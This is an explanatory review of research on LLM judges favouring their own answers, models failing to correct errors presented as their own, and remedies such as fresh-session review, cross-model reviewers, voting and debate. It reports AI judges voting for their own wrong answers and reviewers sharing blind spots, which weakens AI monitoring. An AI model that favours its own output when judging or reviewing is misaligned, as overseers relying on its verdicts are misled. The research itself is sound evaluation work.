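A judge that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself. It got the question wrong, so it may not know enough to see why the other answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the control needed to test this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured whether the judge became less likely to vote for it:

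**self-preference = chance of a vote for its own wrong answer − chance of a vote for another model's wrong answer**

Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, gave its own wrong maths answers a 54.1% chance of a vote on average. This was 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, so those must have had about a 34% chance. Without the control, all 54.1 points would have looked like favouritism. The table shows how much the result varies. For the news summaries, "wrong" means that GPT-5, acting as a separate judge, picked the other summary as better.

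| Judge and task | Chance of a vote for its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths | 28.3% | −2.1 points | 73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma-2-27B, factual questions | 43.2% | +0.9 points | 123 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

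Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The last row of the table is particularly hard to reconcile with the early research, because it gives results from a repeat of Panickssery's experiment on one of the same collections of articles. In that repeat, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

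The 10.4% figure is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular model is unbiased. Some judges favoured themselves after the correction and others did the opposite, so their results partly cancel out. On maths, the average reduction was nearly 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B kept a 20-point preference for its own wrong answers. On factual questions, seven of the 11 judges still showed statistically significant self-preference. The larger models tended to keep more of it.

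The control also complicates the finding that reasoning helps. When Roytburg and colleagues let judges reason before voting, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, including for several Qwen models. Reasoning probably makes a judge better at rejecting wrong answers in general, so it would vote for its own wrong answers less often without being more impartial.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

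Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

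Each model then compared its own answer with an equally good one twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers counted only choices that stayed the same. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer 43.4% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it favoured other models' answers. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference.

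The baseline corrects for how often a judge chooses consistently, but not for the kinds of answers it prefers. The researchers count every pair of outside answers in both directions, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently. A model that prefers short answers and writes short answers would still seem to favour itself. The scores used to establish equal quality also came from two models with their own preferences, so Claude may have applied different standards rather than been too hard on itself.

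In the unlabelled part of their experiment, Chae's team adjusted statistically for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above the others, and Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the adjustment, and without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

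Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's choices had a recognisable pattern. A simple program identified which of the ten models had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. But the task is a weak test of that explanation, because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences and the judges had written none of them.

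## Why do models treat their own errors differently, and is the cause the same as in people?

The best-supported explanation is training. The examples that teach a model to chat almost never show an assistant correcting itself, and training one model on a few thousand examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by about three-quarters. The main causes psychologists propose for the human blind spot do not fit the model experiments well. The closest resemblance is that both people and models tend to stand by an answer presented as theirs, even when someone else wrote it.

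### Few corrections in the training data

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it on example conversations, called instruction data, and usually adjust it further towards replies that people prefer. Tsui traces the blind spot to these later stages. People who write or rate example replies favour polished ones, so the examples mostly show an assistant that is right the first time. Much instruction data now comes from other models, but those models learned from the same kind of examples.

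To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hmm", in eight training datasets.

| Dataset | Type | Median per example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback, Tulu 3 | Ordinary instruction data | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | Reasoning data | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | Reasoning data | 30 | 202 |
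| OpenThoughts3 | Reasoning data | 170 | 278 |

This measure is crude because "but" and "however" often have nothing to do with correcting a mistake, and a long chain of thought will contain more of any common word than a short reply. Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Even if the OpenThoughts3 examples were 50 times as long as ordinary replies, a reply of ordinary length in the same style would still contain three or four of these words. The result for s1K-1.1 is harder to explain, because researchers built it to train reasoning models but its median is zero.

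### Training a model on corrections

A count can show only that the data and the blind spot are correlated. For a more direct test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Collection | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
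| School maths | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder maths | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Part of the fall on the first two collections came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors, which narrows the gap without improving self-correction. But the model's accuracy after errors in its own reply rose sharply on all three collections. More than 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit rather than more mathematics.

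It is less certain that the corrections caused the effect. Tsui concludes from a comparison using a version of the same data that they account for a large share of it. However, the remaining solutions still ruled out wrong options one at a time, which closely resembles making and correcting mistakes. Examples of long reasoning may also teach a model to solve a problem again instead of finding the error.

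The same pattern appears with far more training data. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on 600,000 examples of reasoning, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of comparable Llama chat models. The larger model had a slightly negative blind spot on both maths collections. On school maths, it reached the right answer 91.6% of the time after an error in its own reply and 88.9% of the time after the same error in the user's message. The smaller model had almost no blind spot on the harder maths, but its blind spot on the very easy questions was still 49%.

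Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which let users turn reasoning on or off, complicate the explanation. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error in its own reply only 4.5% of the time, averaged over the three collections. With reasoning on, it did so 89.4% of the time. The model had the same training in both cases. Training on corrections may therefore teach a model to correct itself in one style of answering without changing what it does in others.

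Tsui's training result also seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found that training on more examples of correction improved models' first answers but did not help them fix wrong ones. This is probably because the two studies used different errors. Tsui's model had to correct planted mistakes, many of which it could already correct when they came from a user, while Kang's models had to fix their own wrong answers. Training may teach a model to act on errors it can already recognise without helping it recognise others.

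### Where the word "wait" comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write "wait" during reinforcement learning alone, which is puzzling if corrections come from training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the trained model still used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens.

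By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word "wait" when developers trained them on examples of reasoning. OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate versions, picked it up during pretraining. It wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage and about four times per thousand after the next, when its developers added examples of reasoning to the data. Kou and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who reports that a model learned to reconsider during reinforcement learning should check whether the starting model already wrote the word.

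These results support the training-data explanation for the word "wait", but not necessarily for the ability. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model may therefore recheck its steps without writing "wait".

### Adding "Wait" after an error

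When reasoning models continue from an error in their own reply, they often begin with "Wait". One of them, phi-4-reasoning-plus, did so on 86% of the very easy questions. Tsui therefore took the 14 chat models from the main experiment and, without further training, added "Wait" after the error in their replies. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Position of the error and added word | Very easy questions | School maths | Harder maths |
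|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The word "wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It added no fact about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But the word does suggest an error, because someone who writes "wait" straight after a statement has usually noticed something wrong with it.

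*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, tested how much of a hint the word "Wait" gives. The researchers showed wrong solutions to 40 intermediate versions of OLMo-2, an open model. None of the versions had been through chat training. In one case, a version with 32 billion parameters had to find the input that would make a short program print two words. The program swapped the words it received, but the model gave them in the order the program should print them. After the researchers added "Wait," the model wrote that it had probably got this wrong, then reversed the order.

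They also compared three ways of ending injected wrong solutions to school maths problems: adding nothing, adding "Wait," and adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Replies that acknowledged an error after "Wait" were right about as often as replies to the explicit admission, while the rest did about as well as replies with nothing added. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time after the admission and 10% with nothing added. If it acknowledges an error in half of its replies after "Wait," it will be right about 40% of the time. "Wait" therefore seems to work by leading the model to write that there is a mistake.

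That helps when there is an error, as there always was in Tsui's experiment. Kou and colleagues also looked at sound reasoning, counting how often OLMo-3 wrote "wait" unprompted soon after a sound or a faulty step. The rate was higher after reinforcement learning, rising from 47.1% to 73.7% for faulty steps and from 19.9% to 25.4% for sound ones. The word became a better sign of an error, but the model still wrote it after about a quarter of sound steps.

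### Changing the model's internal state

A model represents each token it processes as lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer of the network. Tsui used these activations to look for an internal difference between the model's own errors and a user's.

For each question, Tsui recorded the activations, a list of numbers, at the last token of the error, first with the error in the model's reply and then with the same error in the user's message. Tsui subtracted the second list from the first, averaged the differences over all the questions, and called the result the conversational-role direction. If one number in the list averages 0.8 when the error is in the model's reply and 0.3 when it is in the user's message, the corresponding number in the direction is 0.5.

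Tsui then used a technique called activation steering to change the activations without changing the conversation. As the model continued from an error in its own reply, Tsui subtracted a multiple of the direction at one layer, which made the activations more like those for a user's error.

On school maths, subtracting three times the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and adding the original direction reduced it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19.0% to 31.4%. The direction came from school maths but also worked on the other two collections, except for Qwen on the very easy questions, where there was little gap to close.

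This is good evidence that the internal difference is part of the cause of the blind spot, but it is not the whole cause. Llama's accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so steering at this strength closed less than 40% of the gap. Stronger steering helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the very easy questions, Llama's accuracy rose to 48.6% and then fell to 27.3% when Tsui subtracted five times the direction. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant message before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

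"Wait" seems to work differently. Tsui found that the word moved the activations along the same direction only 0.09 times as far as subtracting the direction once in Llama, and 0.01 times as far in Qwen. Steering didn't help much until the direction was multiplied by two or three. So there must be at least two routes to a correction, one that depends on the role of the text and another that words like "Wait" trigger. Tsui suspects that the second comes from pretraining, where such words often precede a second look at something, and the results from Essential AI fit this idea. However, Tsui measured the movement at only one layer, so "Wait" might still affect how the model represents roles at other layers.

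The steering results come from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently. Tsui's design changes role and position together, so the direction may partly represent "this is the message to answer" rather than "someone else wrote this". It is therefore not evidence that the model has a sense of authorship.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot depends on whether errors grow or shrink inside the model. In their account, an error is a small disturbance to the model's internal state, and each new token makes the disturbance larger or smaller. A disturbance multiplied by 1.01 at each token would grow to 2.7 times its original size after 100 tokens, while one multiplied by 0.99 would shrink to about a third.

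Petrova and Vejsiu summarise all the steps with one number, the spectral radius ρ. It measures how much a disturbance is stretched each time the combined process repeats, in the direction that grows most. According to their theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own error then persists and makes the wrong continuation look likely. A user's error arrives as input, so the model can judge it from an undisturbed state.

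A correction word gives the internal state a push. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the push, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, works if it exceeds this threshold:

**threshold = (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)**

When ρ is 0.95, the threshold is about 0.026. They estimate the push from "Wait" at 0.243, which is well above it.

The theory assumes that the effect of each step is limited, that one direction of growth dominates, and that each token's internal state is the previous token's state plus an update. The last assumption does not hold for transformers, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, updates add up from layer to layer within one token. The next token starts from its own state and uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

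Petrova and Vejsiu tested the theory on four text models and on systems that generate images and video. They estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two chat models with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. The estimates fall on the sides of 1 that the theory predicts, but chat models and reasoning models differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

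The explanation of "Wait" also contradicts the rest of the theory. It uses a ρ of 0.95, but the rest of the theory implies that a model with that value should have no blind spot for the word to remove. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should work. The proof also contradicts the theorem, which requires the push to be larger than the threshold, because the proof's algebra shows that it must be smaller.

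Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four text models, but their own four figures average about 36%. The 64.5% is Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. In Tsui's benchmark, the model's "own" error was injected text, so it was as much an input as the user's error. The theory would need substantial changes to explain the benchmark results.

### Do the human causes apply to models?

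The introspection illusion depends on trusting one's own thoughts, so it can't explain the result of Tsui's main experiment, in which the model had written neither copy of the error and had no private thoughts about either. Introspection could matter more when a model reviews an answer it reached by reasoning. A researcher could test this by presenting the same chain of thought to the model, once as its own and once as another model's, and measuring how much the reasoning influences its verdict in each case.

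Self-enhancement has a possible counterpart in training. If raters prefer replies that look flawless, a model may learn to avoid admitting mistakes without any wish to think well of itself. But a learned reluctance should be hard to overcome, and adding the word "Wait" overcame most of it. People were harder to sway in the experiments on algorithms and bias, where they still saw less bias in their own decisions when researchers paid them to judge honestly. The comparison is loose because "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, while a payment doesn't.

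Naive realism makes people suspect bias in anyone who disagrees with them. For this to explain the models' behaviour, a model would have to agree with the error in its own reply and disagree with the same error in the user's message. Yet the agents that Chen and colleagues tested often disagreed with the false claim without mentioning it, and recalculated the right value. Chen and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that most chat models accept a user's statement over a conflicting one in an assistant message, whereas naive realism would lead a model to favour its own statement.

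Commitment to a past choice is a better explanation. Text that follows a wrong statement usually builds on it, so a model trained to continue text will tend to do the same. Tsui cites a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that after a model states something false, it often writes more that agrees with it. People in the life-expectancy experiments likewise stayed close to a number they wrongly thought was their own answer, and gave less weight to their real answer when they thought it was someone else's. For both models and people, labelling an answer as their own was enough to make them favour it.

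The results are similar, but the causes may differ. The people may have invented reasons for the number or distrusted the supposed stranger, while the model may only have continued a pattern in text. People also had to choose between two estimates, whereas Tsui's models saw one wrong answer and could leave it unchanged.

Scholten and colleagues argue that language models treat whatever they process as true, and that people have a similar bias towards believing what they are told. This could explain why a model accepts an error in its own reply, but not why it rejects the same error from a user, because the proposed bias applies to text regardless of who wrote it.

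### Did models inherit the blind spot from people?

Tsui suggests that models' failure to correct their own errors comes, at least indirectly, from people. People prefer to write and read polished answers, instruction data reflects that preference, and models trained on the data do not learn to correct themselves. If this is right, the human preference for polished answers would be a cause of the models' behaviour rather than just an analogy for it.

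A finished essay contains few corrections because the writer found the mistakes and removed them. The missing corrections are therefore evidence that people revise their work, not that a bias blind spot keeps them from seeing what is wrong with it. A model trained on finished text learns from the result of revision but not the process, so it may learn that good answers don't contain corrections.

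Pretraining text also includes people catching their own mistakes. One early version of OLMo-2 followed an injected error with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and a new answer, long before any chat training. Models evidently learn something about correction from human writing as a whole, and the polished examples used in later training may make them less likely to use it. Scholten and colleagues argue more broadly that imitation of biased human text does not predict which biases will appear or explain why they persist in different models.

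There is a stronger case that models' blind spot comes from the format of the conversation, because switching on a reasoning mode or adding a single word can nearly remove it. But the human blind spot can also be easy to remove, so this isn't enough to distinguish the two. After students read one short article on the limits of introspection, the usual gap between their ratings of themselves and their classmates disappeared.

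A more important difference is that the human blind spot is a mistaken belief about oneself, while the one in Tsui's benchmark is a failure to correct planted errors. A model could fail to correct these errors and still predict its own error rate perfectly. Different kinds of leniency in models may also have different causes. Reasoning models correct planted errors almost equally well whether the errors are presented as their own or someone else's, but in the experiments on self-attribution bias, more reasoning did not consistently make Claude Sonnet 4 less lenient when it rated the security of its own code.

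### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most helpful test would compare the same models before and after chat training. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) did this for several cognitive biases, including the certainty effect, in which people overvalue a guaranteed outcome. Three pretrained models scored between 0.00 and 0.09 on this bias, while versions with further training scored between 0.17 and 0.67. Most of the other biases also grew, though belief bias sometimes shrank. Chat training can therefore create or strengthen a human-like bias.

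*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* comes closest to such a test for self-correction. Across 240 combinations of model version and task, the models corrected at least one injected error in 231, but at least one of their own in only 154. This gap is not clear evidence of a blind spot, because the two sets of errors were not equally hard. For the models' own errors, the researchers kept only questions that every tested version of the same size had got wrong. The models also saw no role labels, so the experiment could not compare how they treat the same error when it is attributed to two different sources.

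A pretrained model has no "user" and "assistant" labels, but it can continue a written dialogue. A researcher could write one in which Anna says that 7 × 8 is 54, then have the model write either Anna's next line or Ben's reply. If the model corrected the sum more often as Ben than as Anna, it would have learned that difference from ordinary human text. If the difference appeared only after chat training, instruction data or the chat format would be the more likely source. The test would also need dialogues with correct sums, to check whether the model makes Ben disagree more often even when Anna is right.

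Training could also create the opposite pattern. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model on conversations in which the assistant corrects its own mistakes but never the user's, and another on conversations in which it corrects the user's but never its own. If each copy then missed the kind of mistake its training data left uncorrected, there would be little need to propose a deeper cause in how models represent themselves.

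Linking models' failure to correct their own errors to the human blind spot would require evidence about models' beliefs. Researchers could ask a model to predict its own error rate and those of other models, before and after steering it or training it on corrections. If the model then corrected more of its errors but remained just as overconfident about itself, the failure to correct and the overconfidence would probably have separate causes. If its predictions about itself also became more accurate, and it didn't simply predict more errors for every model, the parallel with people would be much more convincing.

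## Which works best: a new label, a fresh conversation or a different reviewer?

Moving an answer into a new conversation changes a model's judgement more than telling the model that someone else wrote it. A different model may find errors that the first one misses, but the strongest models of 2026 make many of the same mistakes. Even a good reviewer doesn't guarantee a better final answer, because the model that revises the work may ignore sound criticism or act on mistaken criticism.

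### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Say that another author wrote the answer | The stated author | Role label, conversation, model |
| Move the answer into a user's message | Role label and position | Earlier conversation, model |
| Paste the answer into a new conversation | Role label and surrounding conversation | Model |
| Send the answer to a different model | Role label, conversation and model | The answer itself |

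Naming an author usually shifts ratings by less than a tenth of the scale, so the practical choice is mostly between moving the answer into a user's message, starting a new conversation and using a different model. These options overlap. Pasting an answer into a new conversation usually also moves it into a user's message, and sending it to a different model does both. If a different model catches more errors than the original model did in its own conversation, the new conversation may explain part of the difference. A fair test therefore compares the different model with the original model in a new conversation.

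### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh conversations on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each: a false fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in practice, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function for counting working days included Saturdays.

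Opus reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that Opus found, and F1 combines the two.

| Where the review took place | What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
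| Same session, second pass | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Song calls the last of these Cross-Context Review. Song included a second pass in the same session to check whether reviewing twice helps by itself. This second pass did clearly worse than Cross-Context Review over the three runs (p = 0.004). But Cross-Context Review was not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a new session that included the original request (p = 0.057).

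Song calculated effect sizes from the first run only, using Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Cross-Context Review's advantage was 0.52 over a single same-session review, 0.57 over a new session with the request and 0.72 over a second pass. These are moderate to fairly large effects, but the first run was unusually favourable, with Cross-Context Review's F1 at 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two runs.

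The paper's first version claimed that the ranking held in all three runs. Song withdrew that claim in the second version and excluded one run of single same-session reviews, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. If Song had included that run, all three comparisons over the full experiment would have been significant.

The control for looking twice has a weakness too. Its second-pass prompt, which Song published in a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), asked Opus to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. If Opus followed this instruction, it may have left out errors it had already reported, which would lower the second pass's score. Pooling the findings of both passes is fairer. In the first run, the two same-session passes together found 53 of the 150 errors, while two Cross-Context Reviews found 64. However,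 when Song paired other runs, two Cross-Context Reviews found as few as 45.

Language may also have affected the scores. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while the same-session reviews were mostly in Korean. The program that matched findings to errors compared their keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some correct findings in English.

Song did not measure the self-correction blind spot directly. Even in the same-session condition, the scripted prompts put the work to be reviewed in the user's message, so the fresh session may not have changed the role label. The prompts also asked reviewers to suggest a fix for each problem, but Song scored only whether they found the planted errors. Because the errors were planted, the results may understate how much a fresh session helps a model find its own errors. In the experiments on self-attribution bias, models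 were most lenient towards work they had actually written in that conversation.

### Debate and voting among copies

A developer can also run several copies of the same model and have them debate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared this with a simple majority vote, using GPT-3.5 on the GSM8K maths problems. Three copies answered each problem, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. This debate took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. After one round, which took six responses, debate had scored 83.2%, so the second round did not help. A vote over six answers scored 85.3%.

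A plausible reason is that a copy can adopt another copy's mistake when it reads the answer, which can't happen when the attempts are separate. The result comes from an old model, but a vote over the same number of answers is still a useful baseline for any elaborate review system.

Debate can also change an opinion without making it more accurate. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of political and other questions. A neutral copy rated its agreement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. Its rating often changed, even when the researchers told one debater to argue badly.

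### The limit of every same-model remedy

Voting helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but it makes the result worse when most attempts err in the same direction. If a model has a 70% chance of giving a biased answer each time, a majority vote over nine answers will be biased about 90% of the time.

A fresh copy of the model can also miss a bias it shares with the original. For example, a model biased against loan applications written in informal language might reject one and cite the applicant's debts. If a fresh copy then reviews the application and the decision, the informal wording will push it towards the same verdict, so it will probably find the rejection reasonable. Telling the copy that the user or another agent made the decision won't help, because the bias comes from the application's wording and from what the model learned in training.

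A fresh conversation can remove a bias that came from the old one. If the user said early on that she disliked an applicant, or mentioned a figure that anchored an estimate, a copy of the model that never saw those remarks would not be affected by them. A fresh copy helps only if it doesn't also receive whatever caused the bias.

### How much does a different model add?

A model with different training may not share the bias. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this idea for mistakes, using 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. Models judged their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. For each pairing, the researchers calculated:

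**verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right**

This is roughly how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points. If the reviewer accepted 30 of the wrong answers instead, only 64% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 4 points.

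Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from reviewing answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues also found that a reviewer accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions more closely resembled those of the model it was reviewing. This is good evidence that a reviewer tends to overlook mistakes it might have made itself.

Part of the advantage of reviewing another family's answers may come from the answers themselves. When a strong model reviews other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more mistakes and probably more obvious ones. Strong models may also gain less from reviewing their own work because they have often checked it already. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did so in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively. Gains were larger for maths and logic than for factual questions, where a reviewer needs much the same knowledge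 as the model that answered.

In a follow-up, Song gave the same 30 pieces by Claude to a fresh session of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, which avoids the problem of unequal answers. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh Claude session, but the difference could be due to chance. Google's smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 24% and 27%, so a different reviewer was not necessarily better.

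Combining reviewers looked more promising. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. Both models found 35 of the 85, and each found some that the other missed. But on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82), so the benefit may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

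Different reviewers also raise different false alarms. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in those models' own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool in the work as nonexistent, so a developer who acted on the warning would remove something correct.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

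Kim's team found a similar pattern in a task closer to a biased judgement. They had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, then compared the ratings with human ones. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. Oddities in the human ratings could partly explain this, because they would make all the models look wrong in the same way.

Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much weaker with this formula:

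**effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)**

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.206, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

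Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information, but this did not always improve the verdict. On one set of comparisons, the three strong models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a panel of six strong and five small models reached 91.5%. On a second set, where the strong models were individually right only about 71% of the time, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A mixed panel seems more likely to help when no single judge is very reliable.

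Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge, make correlated errors.

### Why accurate criticism may change nothing

A reviewer can find an error and still have no effect on the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 4,181 competition maths problems and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In one design, copies of the model worked as a planner, a solver and a separate reviewer. In another, three copies discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

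| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more often right, but the solver usually kept the same answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the system still submitted the old one. The designs also differed in who could see the current answer and who had to approve it, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

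Both designs could retry after an automatic evaluator rejected an answer, so their final accuracy depended partly on outside feedback. But shared discussion was also more accurate on the first submission, at 78.6% against 72.8%. On the easiest problems, neither design beat a single model that could also retry by more than about two percentage points.

The researchers then tried two ways to make the solver more responsive to the reviewer's criticism. The first required the solver to acknowledge the criticism, but it could do so without acting on it. Useful criticism changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The second put the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from, and final accuracy rose to 86.3%. But useful criticism changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% in the original design, so greater responsiveness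 to criticism cannot fully explain the improvement.

Yang and colleagues found the same contrast between precision and influence with Google's Gemma 3, although the designs ranked differently overall. These results are a reason not to judge a review system only by how well its reviewer spots errors. They also don't show that a solver should always accept the reviewer's criticism, since the design that ignored more of the useful criticism also resisted more false alarms.

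Extra review can use many more tokens. The single model used about 48,000 tokens per problem, while the design with a separate reviewer used 400,000 and shared discussion used 616,000.

### When catching more errors lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 40 wrong. A developer can choose between a lenient reviewer and a strict one. The model reworks every answer the reviewer flags, which corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and makes half of the flagged right answers wrong.

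| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 40 | 10 | 24 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 160 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 5 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 | 20 |
| Right answers at the end | 163 | 152 |

The strict reviewer catches more than twice as many errors, but accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. To keep accuracy from falling, it could flag no more than 24 of the right answers. The same calculation applies when a model reviews itself, and using a new label or a different reviewer does not change it.

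The strict reviewer could still be useful if its warnings went to a person instead of triggering automatic changes. The person would find 24 errors by checking the 64 flagged answers, compared with about 13 in a random sample of 64. If she fixed the 24 errors and left the correct answers alone, 184 of the 200 answers would be right.

Weak reviewers are especially likely to reject good work from strong models. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges underestimated the accuracy of better models. In their test, a judge compared other models' answers with its own, so when its own answer was wrong, it marked correct answers as wrong.

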